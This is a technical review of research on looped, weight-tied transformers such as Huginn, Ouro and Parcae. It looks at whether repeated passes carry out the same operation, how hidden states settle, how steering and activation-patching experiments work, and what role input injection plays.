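*Looped Latent Attention* (2026) reports that Huginn's values settle more slowly than its keys, so two passes can attend to the same text tokens in the same proportions and still move different information.

### Why Ouro keeps moving

Ouro's hidden state was still drifting after many more passes than the four it was built for. The change from each pass to the next became small, but shrinking changes can still add up without limit, as the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... does. Far beyond four passes, Ouro's layers also stopped behaving as they had during training.

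One likely reason is that Ouro has no input injection. Blayney and colleagues tested 12-layer models with random weights and found that no design was stable without input injection. Adding it stabilized most of them. The design with Ouro's arrangement of normalization (the steps that rescale the numbers inside a layer) stayed unstable even with injection, so the missing injection may not be the whole explanation.

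Training also affects how a looped model behaves when it runs for more passes. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained small looped models with input injection, always using five passes. When they sent corrections back through all five, increasing the passes from five to 64 after training raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 20.6 to 26.1. When they sent corrections back through only the last two, perplexity rose slightly, from 22.3 to 22.7.

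Huang and colleagues explain that the shortened training does not reward early passes for work specific to their place in the sequence. It rewards a block that can improve whatever state it receives, which favours states that further passes leave unchanged. Huginn's developers used a similar shortcut. The two small models have the same architecture and both tie their weights in the same way, so tying alone does not determine whether a loop settles.

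### The stages within each pass

Earlier research found that ordinary feedforward transformers, which pass data through their layers only once, work in stages. Some layers mainly mix information between tokens, middle layers produce hidden states especially useful for other tasks, and late layers refine the prediction. Blayney and colleagues asked whether a looped model goes through these stages once over all its passes or repeats them in every pass.

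They measured the first stage with a mixing score. If a text token can draw on i text tokens in proportions α₁ to αᵢ, its score is

−(α₁ log α₁ + … + αᵢ log αᵢ) / log i

The score is 0 when all the attention goes to one text token and 1 when it is spread evenly. If there are four text tokens and two of them each get half the attention, the score is log 2 / log 4, or 0.5. For the middle stage, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on each layer's hidden states to pick answers to multiple-choice science questions. For the last stage, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an intermediate hidden state to see what the model would predict from it.

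The stages repeated from pass to pass. In each pass, mixing rose and fell in a similar pattern, probes generally did best in the middle layers, and the logit lens generally became more accurate towards the end. Blayney and colleagues also correlated each model's mixing scores, layer by layer, with those of a feedforward model.

| Looped model | Feedforward model | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
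| Converted Llama | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.89 |
| Parcae 770M | Parcae trained with one pass | 0.81 |
| Ouro-1.4B | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.47 |
| Huginn | Llama 3.2 1B | −0.24 |

Ouro's moderate correlation is more informative than the two high ones, because Ouro was trained as a loop and has no layers outside it. The converted Llama inherited its layers from the model in the second column. The scores for the converted Llama and Parcae also include the layers before and after the loop, which run only once. Ouro's correlation was highest on the first pass, at 0.64.

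Huginn's passes come to resemble one another, but they don't resemble an ordinary network. Blayney and colleagues attribute this difference to Huginn's frequent normalization of the hidden state, which prevents the few extremely large values that seem to cause the stages in other models. When they removed the source of those values from the converted Llama, its stages no longer matched those of the original Llama.

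Ouro's training scores a prediction after every pass, which might by itself push each pass to act like a complete network. To check this, Blayney and colleagues trained small models that always made four passes and scored only the final prediction. The stages still appeared on each pass, though these models were far smaller than Ouro.

Stages can repeat without tied weights, however. Ouro-2.6B's block began as two copies of 24 layers. The two halves have separate parameters, but each goes through the stages, so a four-pass run goes through them eight times. The mixing score is also coarse. It is the same whether attention is split between "cat" and "mat" or between "red" and "blue", so two passes can be at the same stage and use quite different information.

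### Measuring a pass from its own end or from the final output

Wang and Reid came closer to comparing what the layers do. They measured how a small change in one layer's hidden state affects a later hidden state. For a single input, a matrix called the Jacobian gives these effects. The Jacobian lens is the average of such matrices over many inputs, in this case 1,000 passages of 128 text tokens each:

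J = average of ∂h(later) / ∂h(earlier)

The result depends on which later state one chooses. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and every pass leaves the first unchanged and halves the second. The table shows how much of a small change in each number remains in a run of three passes.

| Change made just before | Left at the end of that pass | Left at the end of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Pass 1 | 1 and 0.5 | 1 and 0.125 |
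| Pass 2 | 1 and 0.5 | 1 and 0.25 |
| Pass 3 | 1 and 0.5 | 1 and 0.5 |

The passes do exactly the same thing, but only the middle column makes this obvious.

Wang and Reid compared their maps by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two maps with the same pattern and near 0 for unrelated ones, whatever their overall size. In Ouro-2.6B, they first measured how each application of a layer affected the final output. Maps for the same layer on different passes had an average similarity of 0.676, compared with 0.711 for all pairs of maps. By this measure, a layer's effects on different passes were no more similar to each other than to the effects of other layers.

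Those averages are not quite a fair comparison, because two uses of the same layer are on average 80 layer applications apart, compared with about 64 for pairs in general. The trend with distance is better evidence. Similarity fell smoothly from 0.989 for adjacent applications to 0.804 at a distance of 48 and 0.087 at 190, with no jump at multiples of 48, where both applications use the same layer.

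They then measured effects on the end of each pass and compared layers at the same distance from that end. In Ouro, the average similarity rose to 0.885, compared with 0.716 when the distances did not match and 0.555 for random pairs. Passes 3 and 4 were especially similar, at 0.988. In Huginn, which they ran for 16 passes, the maps leading to the end of pass 8 and to the end of pass 12 had a similarity of 0.9991. Shifting one set by a whole pass reduced this to 0.43.

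Both of Ouro's baselines come from Ouro itself, so they do not show how similar the maps would be in an untied network divided into four equal stretches. Layers at the same position in each stretch of such a network might have something in common too. Averaging over passages can also hide differences between passes. If one pass strengthens a signal in half of the passages and weakens it in the others, and the next pass does the reverse, their average maps can be identical.

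### What "the same mechanism" means here

The example with two numbers shows that both of Wang and Reid's results can be true of a block that does the same thing on every pass. A change made in an early pass goes through more later passes than one made in a late pass, so its effect on the final output is usually different. The absence of a trace of tying in the final output is therefore poor evidence against repetition.

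Rounds 7 and 8 of LovB are similar in this respect. The same domains act in both rounds, and each round leaves a hydroxyl group, but the two groups end up at different places in the molecule. A chemist would group the rounds together when describing what LovB does in each, but would distinguish them when tracing where a particular hydroxyl group came from.

Under Glennan's Law, a mechanism is a mechanism for some phenomenon. If the phenomenon is the revision of the hidden state during a pass, the maps measured from each pass's own end support calling the passes instances of one type. If the phenomenon is a pass's contribution to the final prediction, the passes have different roles in one longer process. The phrase "acting again" fits the first description better, because a thing can do the same job twice even if the second time affects the result differently. But the evidence for that description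 is strong only on average, and for Huginn it may have a much less interesting explanation.

### Agreement that a fixed point guarantees

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, argue that many measures of similarity have to agree once a loop has settled. The proof takes two lines:

1. If F(h*) = h* and some pass ends at h*, every later pass starts and ends at h*.
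2. Anything calculated only from the block and its current state is then the same on all later passes, whatever the earlier ones did.

This covers attention proportions, Jacobians and the features a probe reads. It also covers skipping a pass, which changes nothing if the pass would have returned the same state.

For example, a block might subtract 1 from any state h above 3 and otherwise replace h with 0.5h + 1. Starting from 6, it produces 5, 4, 3, 2.5, 2.25 and then values that approach 2. Passes 20 and 21 look almost identical, and both look like passes through a simpler block that always applies 0.5h + 1. Someone who measured only those two passes could not tell that the first three subtracted 1.

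The state does not have to settle exactly. Suppose that near the fixed point each change is at most L times the one before, where L is less than 1, and that the next pass changes the state by ε. All the remaining passes together can then move it by at most

ε + Lε + L²ε + … = ε / (1 − L)

If L is 0.5 and ε is 0.01, the state can move by no more than 0.02 in total, so measurements that vary smoothly with the state will barely change.

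Zhang and colleagues also show that the problem arises in practice. They trained 64 small looped transformers on two tasks with binary digits. All were perfect at the lengths they had trained on, but on longer inputs some solved every problem and others solved none. Yet in all 50 models with enough correct answers to test, skipping a single pass never made a correct answer wrong. The Jacobians of neighbouring passes had similarities between 0.85 and 0.99, and none of the similarity measures correlated with accuracy on longer inputs.

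They did not test Huginn or Ouro, so how far the objection applies to those models depends on when they settle. Huang and colleagues measured settling in small models of Huginn's kind, counting a text token as settled once each further pass changed its state by less than 2%. Of the text tokens that settled, half did so by pass 7 in a model trained with an average of 5 passes, and by pass 11 in one trained with an average of 25. Huginn was trained with an average of about 32. Blayney and colleagues also found that probes on Huginn kept improving for roughly ten passes.

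Wang and Reid's comparison of passes 8 and 12 therefore falls around the time Huginn is probably settling, and much of the 0.9991 may reflect that. The drop to 0.43 doesn't rule this out, because a settled model also gives different maps when one of them covers an extra pass. The result may provide little evidence about Huginn's first few passes, when its state changes most.

The objection weakens the evidence from matching attention proportions in Huginn, Parcae and the converted Llama in the same way, although the matches still hold. Once a loop has settled, its passes have the same input, activities and result, so they meet almost any standard for being tokens of one type. But these passes only maintain a finished state, so their similarity is weak evidence about how the model reached that state.

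Ouro's results are more reliable because Ouro does not reach a fixed point. Its average similarity of 0.885 and the stages that appear from its first pass onwards are evidence of repetition while the model is still computing its answer. Even so, its passes become more alike as its state changes less. Wang and Reid found that the prediction after the third pass already matched the final one for 92% of text tokens, which may help explain why passes 3 and 4 scored 0.988. A fixed point also would not explain why the final output shows no trace of tying, since it does not make maps differ.

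Another test is to let one pass use what a different pass has stored. Huang and colleagues report that when every pass reads the last pass's keys and values for earlier text tokens, accuracy on GSM8K barely changes in Huginn but collapses in Ouro. A settled state would explain the Huginn result. The evidence on Ouro conflicts, because *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) cites a test by Ouro's developers in which keeping only the last pass's keys and values barely reduced accuracy, while keeping only the first pass's reduced it from 78.9% to 18.7%.

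So the state after Ouro's first pass, at least, does not contain the same information as the states after later passes. The block may still work the same way on the first pass as on later ones. The first pass starts from the token embeddings, while each later pass starts from a state that training has shaped to yield a prediction, and the same operation would produce different results from such different inputs.

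## How the same weights can do different things on different passes

A block's attention can draw on different text tokens on different passes even though its weights stay the same, so the passes may carry out different operations rather than just apply one operation to different hidden states.

Suppose a layer can attend to two text tokens, one with key (1, 0) and value 10, the other with key (0, 1) and value 20. If the hidden state produces the query (5, 0), the match scores are 5 and 0. Attention turns these into proportions of about 0.993 and 0.007, so the layer fetches roughly 10.07. If the hidden state produces the query (0, 5), the layer fetches roughly 19.93. The weights are the same in both cases. One could describe this as one operation, fetching the value whose key matches the query, or as two, fetching the first value and fetching the second.

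### A block that runs a program

In *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023) chose the weights of a looped transformer by hand so that it works like a small computer. Its hidden state contains a list of commands, a memory for data and a scratchpad for work in progress. The scratchpad includes a program counter, which gives the position of the next command. On each pass, attention finds the command at that position and copies it to the scratchpad. The block then fetches the data, does the calculation, writes the result to memory and updates the counter.

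The simplest version has nine layers and one type of command, called SUBLEQ:

mem[b] = mem[b] − mem[a]; if the result is 0 or less, go to command c

Suppose the memory holds x = 3, y = 5 and z = 0. One pass subtracts x from z, which makes z equal to −3. The next pass subtracts z from y, which makes y equal to 8. Each pass subtracts, but together they add 3 to 5. With enough memory, programs made only of such commands can compute anything an ordinary computer can.

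In a more flexible version, the command also selects a function:

mem[c] = f_m(mem[a], mem[b])

The number m determines which operation the model runs on each pass, from a list built into the weights, so the model might multiply two matrices on one pass and take square roots on the next.

This construction shows why it helps to distinguish the executor, the block that fetches a command and carries it out, from the operation it carries out on a particular pass, such as multiplying matrices. The executor can be the same on every pass while the operation changes.

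Giannou and colleagues caution against relying too heavily on the comparison with a processor, and note that nobody trains real language models the way they built theirs. Their construction shows what fixed weights can do, but not what training produces.

### One step, two steps or none

In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang studied looped transformers with learned weights. Each input lists ten arrows between numbered nodes, with one arrow leaving each node, followed by a starting node and a number of steps. If the arrows form the circle 0 → 1 → … → 9 → 0, eight steps from node 0 lead to node 8. The arrows differ from input to input, so the model has to look them up.

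The block had two layers and ran eight times in some models and six in others. Training scored only the final answer, so it did not require any particular division of work between the passes. To track an eight-step walk, Wu, Hu and Zhang applied the output layer after every pass and recorded the most common prediction over 5,120 test problems. The table shows how many nodes that prediction advanced on each pass in four of the models. It starts at pass 2 because there was no clear prediction before the first pass.

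| Model | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 | Pass 5 | Pass 6 | Pass 7 | Pass 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, eight passes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, eight passes | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, eight passes | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D, six passes | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | – |

Model B uses the same weights on every pass, but it advances one node on some passes, two on others and none at the end. It may stop at the end only because it has settled on an answer, but that would not explain the mix of ones and twos before then. Model C pauses on pass 3 and then moves on, so settling cannot explain that pause. Five of the twelve eight-pass models advanced one node per pass, as we would expect if they were repeating one step.

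These predictions do not directly show what happens inside the block, as Wu, Hu and Zhang acknowledge. A pass that leaves the prediction unchanged may still do useful computation. A pass that advances two nodes might take one step in each of its two layers, repeating an operation within the pass.

### Steering a frozen block

As in Huginn, only the hidden state can make one pass of these models differ from another. Wu, Hu and Zhang tested whether changing that state could select the next step. They froze the weights of model D, let it finish an eight-step problem, and inserted a small adjustable map J before one extra pass:

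h(7) = F(J(h(6)))

J has 25,088 parameters, and it rescales, mixes and shifts the numbers within each token's vector. It works on each token separately, so only the frozen block can look up an arrow elsewhere in the input. One version of J learned to make the extra pass advance one node, and another learned to make it advance two. In the circle, the right answer would be 9 for the first version and 0 for the second.

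Without J, the extra pass advanced one node in 48.2% of problems on new graphs. The one-step version of J raised this to 99.6%, and the two-step version produced a two-node advance in 98.2%. In a related test with two steered passes in a row, the prediction was right in 78.9% of cases after the second pass, but in only 0.66% when read out just before the block ran that second time, so J alone did not produce the answer.

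The control weakened quickly when Wu, Hu and Zhang reused the same map. The table shows how often the prediction was still in the right place after each extra pass.

| Extra passes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step each time | 99.6% | 93.6% | 57.9% | 20.5% | 9.7% |
| Two steps each time | 98.0% | 68.1% | 23.4% | 10.8% | 10.6% |

With ten nodes, guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The order of the maps also mattered. Applying the one-step map and then the two-step map reached the right node in 65.3% of problems, while the reverse order reached it in 74.5%, although both should advance three nodes. A likely reason for the decline is that J was trained on hidden states from the end of an ordinary run, and each steered pass produces a state less like those.

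In a separate set of eight-pass models, training J for repeated use enabled it to continue a walk through pass 16, but not reliably beyond that. On circular graphs excluded from training, accuracy was 97.4% over passes 9 to 16 and 35.1% over passes 17 to 32.

### Exchanging attention patterns

To find out how the hidden state selects a step, Wu, Hu and Zhang used activation patching, which copies some activations from one run into another and lets the second run continue. They patched attention heads, which operate in parallel within a layer, each with its own queries, keys and values. A head's output is its attention pattern α, the proportion it draws from each token, multiplied by the values V.

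Suppose that two runs use different graphs and J steers both to take one step. Run 1 is at node C, and its graph has the arrow C → D. Run 2 is at node A, and its graph has the arrows A → B and C → E. If the pattern determines where the head looks and the values determine what it finds there, patching run 2 should have these effects:

| Copied from run 1 into run 2 | Head output | Expected answer |
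|---|---|---|
| Nothing | α₂V₂ | B |
| Attention pattern | α₁V₂ | E |
| Whole output | α₁V₁ | D |

E is especially informative because neither run would normally give it. Getting E requires looking where run 1 looked but reading run 2's graph. On average across three models, copying the pattern produced E in 77.8% of cases, and copying the whole output produced D in 80.9%.

Wu, Hu and Zhang then swapped attention patterns between a one-step run and a two-step run on the same input, leaving each run's values unchanged. Giving the one-step run the two-step run's second-layer patterns raised the share of two-step answers from 0.1% to 65.9%. The reverse swap raised the share of one-step answers from 0.5% to 78.5%. Changing the attention patterns was often enough to switch the step, but not always, so other parts of the hidden state matter too. These averages do not describe graph models in general,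 because Wu, Hu and Zhang picked these three models for having made predictions that advanced by both one and two nodes.

They repeated some of the tests on Ouro-2.6B, with a graph described in ordinary sentences about ten people passing a letter. They first trained Ouro further on problems of one to four steps, then froze it and trained J on problems of up to eight. Ouro solved none of 256 eight-step problems without J and 251 with it. When they copied the attention patterns of 16 heads on the fourth pass from the run with J into the run without it, Ouro solved 248. It solved none when they copied only the values, or when they copied patterns from the wrong pass or from other heads.

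This is strong evidence that J works through attention in Ouro, but weaker evidence about how Ouro handles ordinary text, because the extra training and J itself created the behaviour the tests measured.

### What training makes available

If J selects an operation, the block must already be able to perform it. Wu, Hu and Zhang examined this by training five pairs of eight-pass models. Both models in a pair started with the same weights and saw the same problems. One was scored only on its prediction after the last pass, while the other also had to predict, after each earlier pass, the next node on the path. The researchers then froze the models and trained new maps for one additional pass.

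| Training | Extra pass without J | One step with J | Two steps with J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | Keeps the answer | 66.5% | 50.5% |
| Every step | Advances one node | 100% | 13.2% |

Scoring every step made the one-step operation reliable but left the two-step operation much harder to obtain. Wu, Hu and Zhang take this as evidence that J uses what the block has learned and does not supply a new algorithm. Their interpretation is supported by the fact that the same kind of map worked much better with some blocks than with others, although a more powerful map might have produced operations that this one did not.

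Tying the weights therefore does not by itself determine whether a model repeats a step or whether its loop settles. In each pair, one model learned to take a step on every pass, and the other learned to stop at the answer.

### Telling the block which pass it is on

Many designs give the block an iteration embedding, a vector that depends on the pass number. In the Universal Transformer, Dehghani and colleagues built this vector from sine and cosine waves of different wavelengths. *LoopMTP* (2026) appends a scaled pass number to each text token's vector and normalizes the vectors differently on each pass.

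Does such a block still apply one function? Take F(h) = 0.5h + 1, and suppose that the model adds 0 to the hidden state before the first pass and 2 before the second. The first pass then computes 0.5h + 1 and the second computes 0.5h + 2. These are different functions of the hidden state. But they are also one function of the hidden state and the pass number together:

G(h, t) = F(h + p(t))

Here p(t) is the number added before pass t. However, this answer works for every network. An untied stack also applies a single function G(h, t), defined as F₁(h) when t is 1, F₂(h) when t is 2, and so on. Writing the passes as one function is therefore no evidence that they are one mechanism. It is more useful to ask how much of the calculation they share. In the small example, they share everything except the number added.

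Letting passes differ can make a tied network more accurate. Xu and Sato (2024), in *On Expressive Power of Looped Transformers*, analysed a small tied network that looks up an item in a list of values over repeated passes. They could guarantee only that its error would not exceed the biggest gap between neighbouring values. Multiplying the MLP's output by factors that depend on the pass made an exact lookup possible. In an experiment on counting the edits needed to turn one string into another, these factors raised accuracy from 47.7% to 88.3% for the longer strings at 100 passes. The small network that generates the factors adds parameters, which may account for some of the gain.

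In *How to Loop Your Transformer*, Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) tested relaxed sharing, in which each pass adds its own small correction to the common weights. In models with 300 million parameters, the benefit grew with the number of passes. The corrections barely helped with two passes but clearly helped with four and eight, and they added only 1.1–4.3% to the parameters outside the embeddings.

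A model with pass-specific parameters needs a rule for choosing them when it runs for more passes than it did in training, as Le and colleagues point out. *LoopSight* (2026), a looped model for images, uses a formula for its iteration embedding. The part that changes from pass to pass shrinks towards zero, so later passes apply nearly the same function to the hidden state.

A benefit from extra passes does not show that the passes repeat the same operation. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) tested looped models with and without a learned iteration embedding on problems outside their training range, and accuracy kept improving up to about 36 passes in both cases.

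### One mechanism or several

A model like B can be described as one mechanism with several operations. The patching results support this description, because the same heads, with the same weights, take part in both one-step and two-step moves, and changing where they attend often converts one kind of move into the other. Biochemists similarly count LovB as one module, although it does different chemistry in different rounds. But this description does not explain why a particular pass advanced by two nodes.

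Glennan's Law identifies a mechanism by what it does, so advancing one node and advancing two could instead have different mechanisms that share parts of one block. The training results give this view some support, since scoring every step made one operation easy to select and the other hard, but they compare different models. A better test would be to disable the one-step operation in a single model and check whether the two-step operation still worked. If the two always failed together, there would be little reason to count them as separate mechanisms.

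On a stricter view, passes share one mechanism only if they repeat the same operation. This fits the five models that advance one node at a time, and it fits the literal meaning of "again". In model B, however, it would put passes 3 and 4 in one group and passes 2, 5 and 6 in another. It also depends heavily on how one describes the operation. Every pass of the SUBLEQ computer subtracts, even when the passes together perform an addition. Similarly, if a two-node pass in model B takes one step in each layer, the same operation repeats throughout.

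The first two views are compatible if one counts executors and the other counts operations. The stricter view is right about when an operation acts again, but a change of operation is a poor reason to count a second executor. In model B, one executor acts on every pass, but the two-node operation acts again only on pass 4.

### How much an executor explains

Wu, Hu and Zhang suggest that the block is "a reusable executor" and that the changing hidden state determines what it does on each pass. The most serious objection is that an executor can be so general that identifying it explains almost nothing. A laptop's processor can run both a spreadsheet and a chess program, but saying that it carried out its instructions does not explain how either program works.

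*Fixed Universal Transformers* (Liu, Andoni and Hsu, 2026) strengthens this objection with a proof about transformers that have attention but no MLPs. One looped layer with fixed weights can reproduce any transformer in a given class, including one whose layers are all different, by changing only the embedding that turns the input into vectors. This holds with probability 1 even when the weights are random. In such a case, you can't tell from the shared weights which algorithm is running, because the embedding contains the program. It would be accurate to call the passes one mechanism for executing the program, but that wouldn't explain how the model solves a problem.

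Trained blocks are probably much less general than this. For transformers with two or more heads per layer, the construction needs vectors whose length grows exponentially with the number of layers. With eight heads and 12 layers, the growth factor is 8¹², or about 69 billion, whereas real hidden states have thousands of numbers per token. The training comparison also suggests that a block's weights restrict what J can select. A fully general block would not get one step right every time but two steps right only 13.2% of the time.

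The weights of the graph models therefore seem to contain a few operations, and the hidden state selects among them rather than specifying an arbitrary program. On this view, the executor helps explain what the model does only when combined with an account of which operations the model learned. That account depends on using a weak map such as J, because a map powerful enough to select any operation might be performing part of that operation itself.

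## Whether each pass works on its own output or on the input again

The hidden state can select what a block does on the next pass only if that pass uses the state, and tied weights do not guarantee that it will. Huginn's core receives the encoded text again on every pass, so it could in principle start over each time without using the previous result.

### What "its own output" requires

A block works on its own output only if the block can take that output as input, the next pass depends on it, and the same block both produces and receives it.

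Ouro's block takes one vector for each text token and returns vectors of the same length, so Zhu and colleagues can run it several times between the layer that turns text into vectors and the layer that produces predictions. The whole model could not be run on its own output in this way, because it takes text tokens and returns a score for every possible next token. But matching lengths are a weak requirement, since the layers of an ordinary transformer also return vectors of the length they receive, even though each layer runs only once.

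A block can run on every pass without working on its own output. For example, it could compute e + 1 from the encoded input e each time, whatever hidden state it received.

The copied-layer network meets both requirements, because its second block can take the first block's output and depends on it exactly as the loop's second pass does. Even an untied network meets them. The only dispute is whether what produces the output and what receives it are the same mechanism. They are the same in both the loop and the copied-layer network if a mechanism is a function, only in the loop if it is a stored block, and in neither if it is a process.

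Experiments on trained models can show how much a pass depends on the one before it, but not whether both passes belong to one mechanism.

### How much of the last result a pass uses

With input injection, the update is

h(t+1) = F(h(t), e)

and the previous state and the input can matter to different degrees. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) writes the update of one such model as a sum:

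h(t+1) = A ⊙ h(t) + f(h(t), e)

The term A ⊙ h(t) keeps a fraction, between 0 and 1, of each number in the previous state. The block adds f(h(t), e), which it calculates from the previous state and the input. An earlier result can therefore carry over as a partial copy or influence the next state through f.

A version with a single number, h(t+1) = a × h(t) + e, shows the effect of the fraction a. Suppose e changes after the state has settled. The table shows how much of the gap between the old result and the new one remains.

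| Fraction kept (a) | After 1 pass | After 2 passes | After 4 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 81% | 66% |

Each pass starts over from the input when a is 0 and mostly continues from the previous pass's result when a is 0.9. There is no cutoff between these values at which a pass stops working on the previous result.

Blayney and colleagues estimated a comparable number for three ordinary models that other researchers had converted into loops with injection. The estimates were between 0.45 and 0.52, so about half of the copied part remains after each pass. The estimates leave out f, which can also carry earlier results forward, and they do not apply to Huginn or Ouro, which rescale the hidden state.

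Without injection, each pass works only on the previous pass's output, so the influence of the starting state can fade. For example, repeatedly applying the block F(h) = 0.5h + 1 brings the state close to 2 from any starting point, and after enough passes almost nothing remains of the start. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (Labovich, 2026) proves more generally that, for almost all settings of the weights, a loop without injection has only isolated fixed points, and the input can at most determine which of them the state approaches. If such a loop settles, it may therefore retain very little of the text. Ouro normally makes only four passes, so a result about long runs need not apply to it.

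### Changing Huginn's input partway through

Wang and Reid tested Huginn by changing the embedded input, e, during runs of 16 passes. If the hidden state stored an answer once the model had found it, changing e late in the run should make little difference.

In one experiment, Wang and Reid weakened the input from a chosen pass onwards. With the input at three quarters of normal strength, the model still produced its original next token for at least seven of eight prompts. At a quarter or less, it did so for none, even when they weakened the input for only the last four passes. They also removed the input from pass 8 onwards and tracked the expected answer's rank among all possible tokens, as read from the state. The median rank was 11 up to pass 7. It fell to 2,749 on pass 8 and to about 40,000 after that, which is no better than chance.

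This may only show that the core malfunctions without the input, which Huginn's training always supplied at full strength. Wang and Reid's other experiment avoids the problem by replacing e with the encoding of a different prompt. They used three pairs of prompts, and the two prompts in each pair had the same length and differed by one word. The final answer changed to the new prompt's answer in all 30 configurations, even when the replacement came as late as pass 12. The old answer faded within about two passes, and the new one came close to the top rank within about four.

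Wang and Reid conclude that Huginn keeps recomputing its state from the input, with a memory of about two passes. An answer can stay readable through all 16 passes, but only because the model regenerates it from the input each time. The test that changed the input used only three pairs of prompts, but a test that left the input alone supports the same conclusion. In that test, Wang and Reid removed from the hidden state the ten directions that best captured its content. Removing them near the end of the run left none of 28 correct answers intact, while removing them only in an earlier stretch of passes left 27 intact, presumably because later passes rebuilt what was missing.

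Even so, Huginn's passes build on the results of earlier ones. If each pass started over from the input, the new answer would have reached its final rank one pass after the swap instead of about four. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) also measured how well Huginn predicts each next token of a prompt after every pass. Accuracy was 45% after the first pass, which has only noise and the input to work on, and rose to 62%, with nearly all of the gain by pass 10. The weights and the input stayed the same, so the improvement must have come through the results of earlier passes.

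A model with injection can also depend much more strongly on its earlier results. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, trained small looped models with injection to simulate a simple machine whose current state and next symbol determine its new state. The models worked out the machine's state after the eighth symbol on pass 8, after the ninth on pass 9, and so on. After pass 8, Zhou and colleagues replaced the eighth symbol's vector with one from a run that had different earlier symbols, and left the injected input unchanged. In all 237 test pairs in each of ten models, the model then followed the other run exactly for the remaining 24 symbols.

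The injected input still specified the original symbols, but the altered result had more effect. The task probably explains much of the difference from Huginn. Each step of the machine needs the result of the previous step, whereas Huginn's training rewards reaching a good prediction from a random start after a variable number of passes.

### What Ouro carries from one pass to the next

Ouro does not receive the text again after the first pass. Olszowiec and colleagues added random noise to the starting state at the last position of the prompt. With noise four times the size of the state, Ouro wrote either broken text or fluent text unrelated to the prompt, which they call "prompt amnesia". With noise fifty times the size of the state, Huginn's answers stayed about as fluent and relevant as before. The comparison is uneven because Ouro's starting state contains the prompt, while Huginn's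 is already random. Geiping and colleagues had earlier found that Huginn's state follows similar paths from different random starts.

According to Wang and Reid, each pass of Ouro turns its result into a state that the output layer can read, and the next pass encodes that state afresh. The state is most readable at the points where training scores a prediction. It gives the final prediction for 92% of text tokens at the end of pass 3, but for only 71% after 47 more layer applications, one layer before the end of pass 4.

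Wang and Reid traced one idea from one pass to the next with the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is...". In the middle layers of the first pass, they could read only words such as "boots" and "footwear". In the second, third and fourth passes, they could read "Italy", which does not appear in the prompt.

They then used the Jacobian lens to map a state from the middle of pass 2 to the middle of pass 3. They did the same within a single pass and in Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer.

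| Mapping | Layer applications apart | Similarity of states | Italy recovered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Ouro, within a pass | 11–23 | 0.3–0.5 | Yes |
| Ouro, from pass 2 to pass 3 | 32–60 | 0.31–0.45 | No |

Distance alone does not explain the failure, because the signal for Italy survived a mapping across 39 layer applications in Qwen, even though the overall similarity was lower there. In the state mapped across Ouro's boundary, the signal for Italy was about a tenth as strong as in the actual later state, while the mapped state as a whole kept 27–46% of its size.

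Wang and Reid say that the boundary destroys this content, which is too strong if they mean that the information is gone. Their map is linear and averages over many texts, so it can miss information that the next pass extracts in a more complicated way. The third pass has only the state it receives, so that state must contain either Italy in another form or enough of the riddle for the block to work out Italy again.

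Later passes can reverse some changes to the state. When Wang and Reid replaced one concept in the state with another, such as one country with another, on passes 2, 3 and 4, the answer changed to match in 38% of trials. When they did this on pass 2 alone, the answer changed to match in only 21%. In the trials that failed with pass 2 alone, the new answer typically ranked seventh at the end of that pass and 44th by the end of the run, while the original answer returned to first place.

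Ouro recovered when a single concept's direction was removed on pass 2, keeping all 42 correct answers, but it kept only 6 when ten directions were removed. Huginn kept 27 of 28 answers after a similar removal partway through its run. The two results are not strictly comparable because Ouro had fewer passes left in which to recover, but we would expect this gap if Huginn can rebuild from the input and Ouro only from what remains in the state.

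### Two models that differ in several ways

Huginn has injection and Ouro does not, but they also differ in which predictions are scored during training and in the rest of their training. Wang and Reid therefore caution against concluding that injection causes the way content persists in Huginn. They attribute the loss of the Italy signal in Ouro to its scored boundaries rather than its lack of injection, and call for small models that differ only in whether they have injection.

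In *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained such a pair, with 730 million parameters each. Injection raised accuracy from 48.3% to 54.9% on BBH-CoT, a set of varied reasoning problems with worked examples in the prompt, but lowered it from 32.8% to 29.2% on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. They suggest that injection helps later passes use the prompt, but may also pull the state back towards the input when the calculation requires the state to move away from it. They did not test this explanation or repeat the training runs to see how much the scores vary by chance.

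Other comparisons give conflicting results on whether loops need injection. In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026), a model with a prelude, a looped core and a coda failed to train without injection, although Huang and colleagues successfully trained a similar design without it. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), adding injection raised the loss from 1.78 to about 1.90. The benefit evidently depends on the rest of the design. These studies measured accuracy or loss, not how much later passes rely on earlier results, so they do not answer Wang and Reid's question about persistence.

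### Continuing or starting afresh

Huginn receives the original input again on every pass, along with the output of the previous pass. It can therefore recover information that an earlier pass lost, and if the input is replaced partway through, its output should soon follow the new input. Ouro works only on the previous pass's output, so it can recover lost information only if the rest of that output implies it.

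An Ouro pass therefore continues the last one in the sense that it relies entirely on that pass's result. It also resembles a fresh run, because it puts the result into a new form and goes through similar stages of processing again. But a fresh run on the same input would give the same result every time. The first pass got no further than footwear and the second reached Italy, so the first pass's output must have made the difference.

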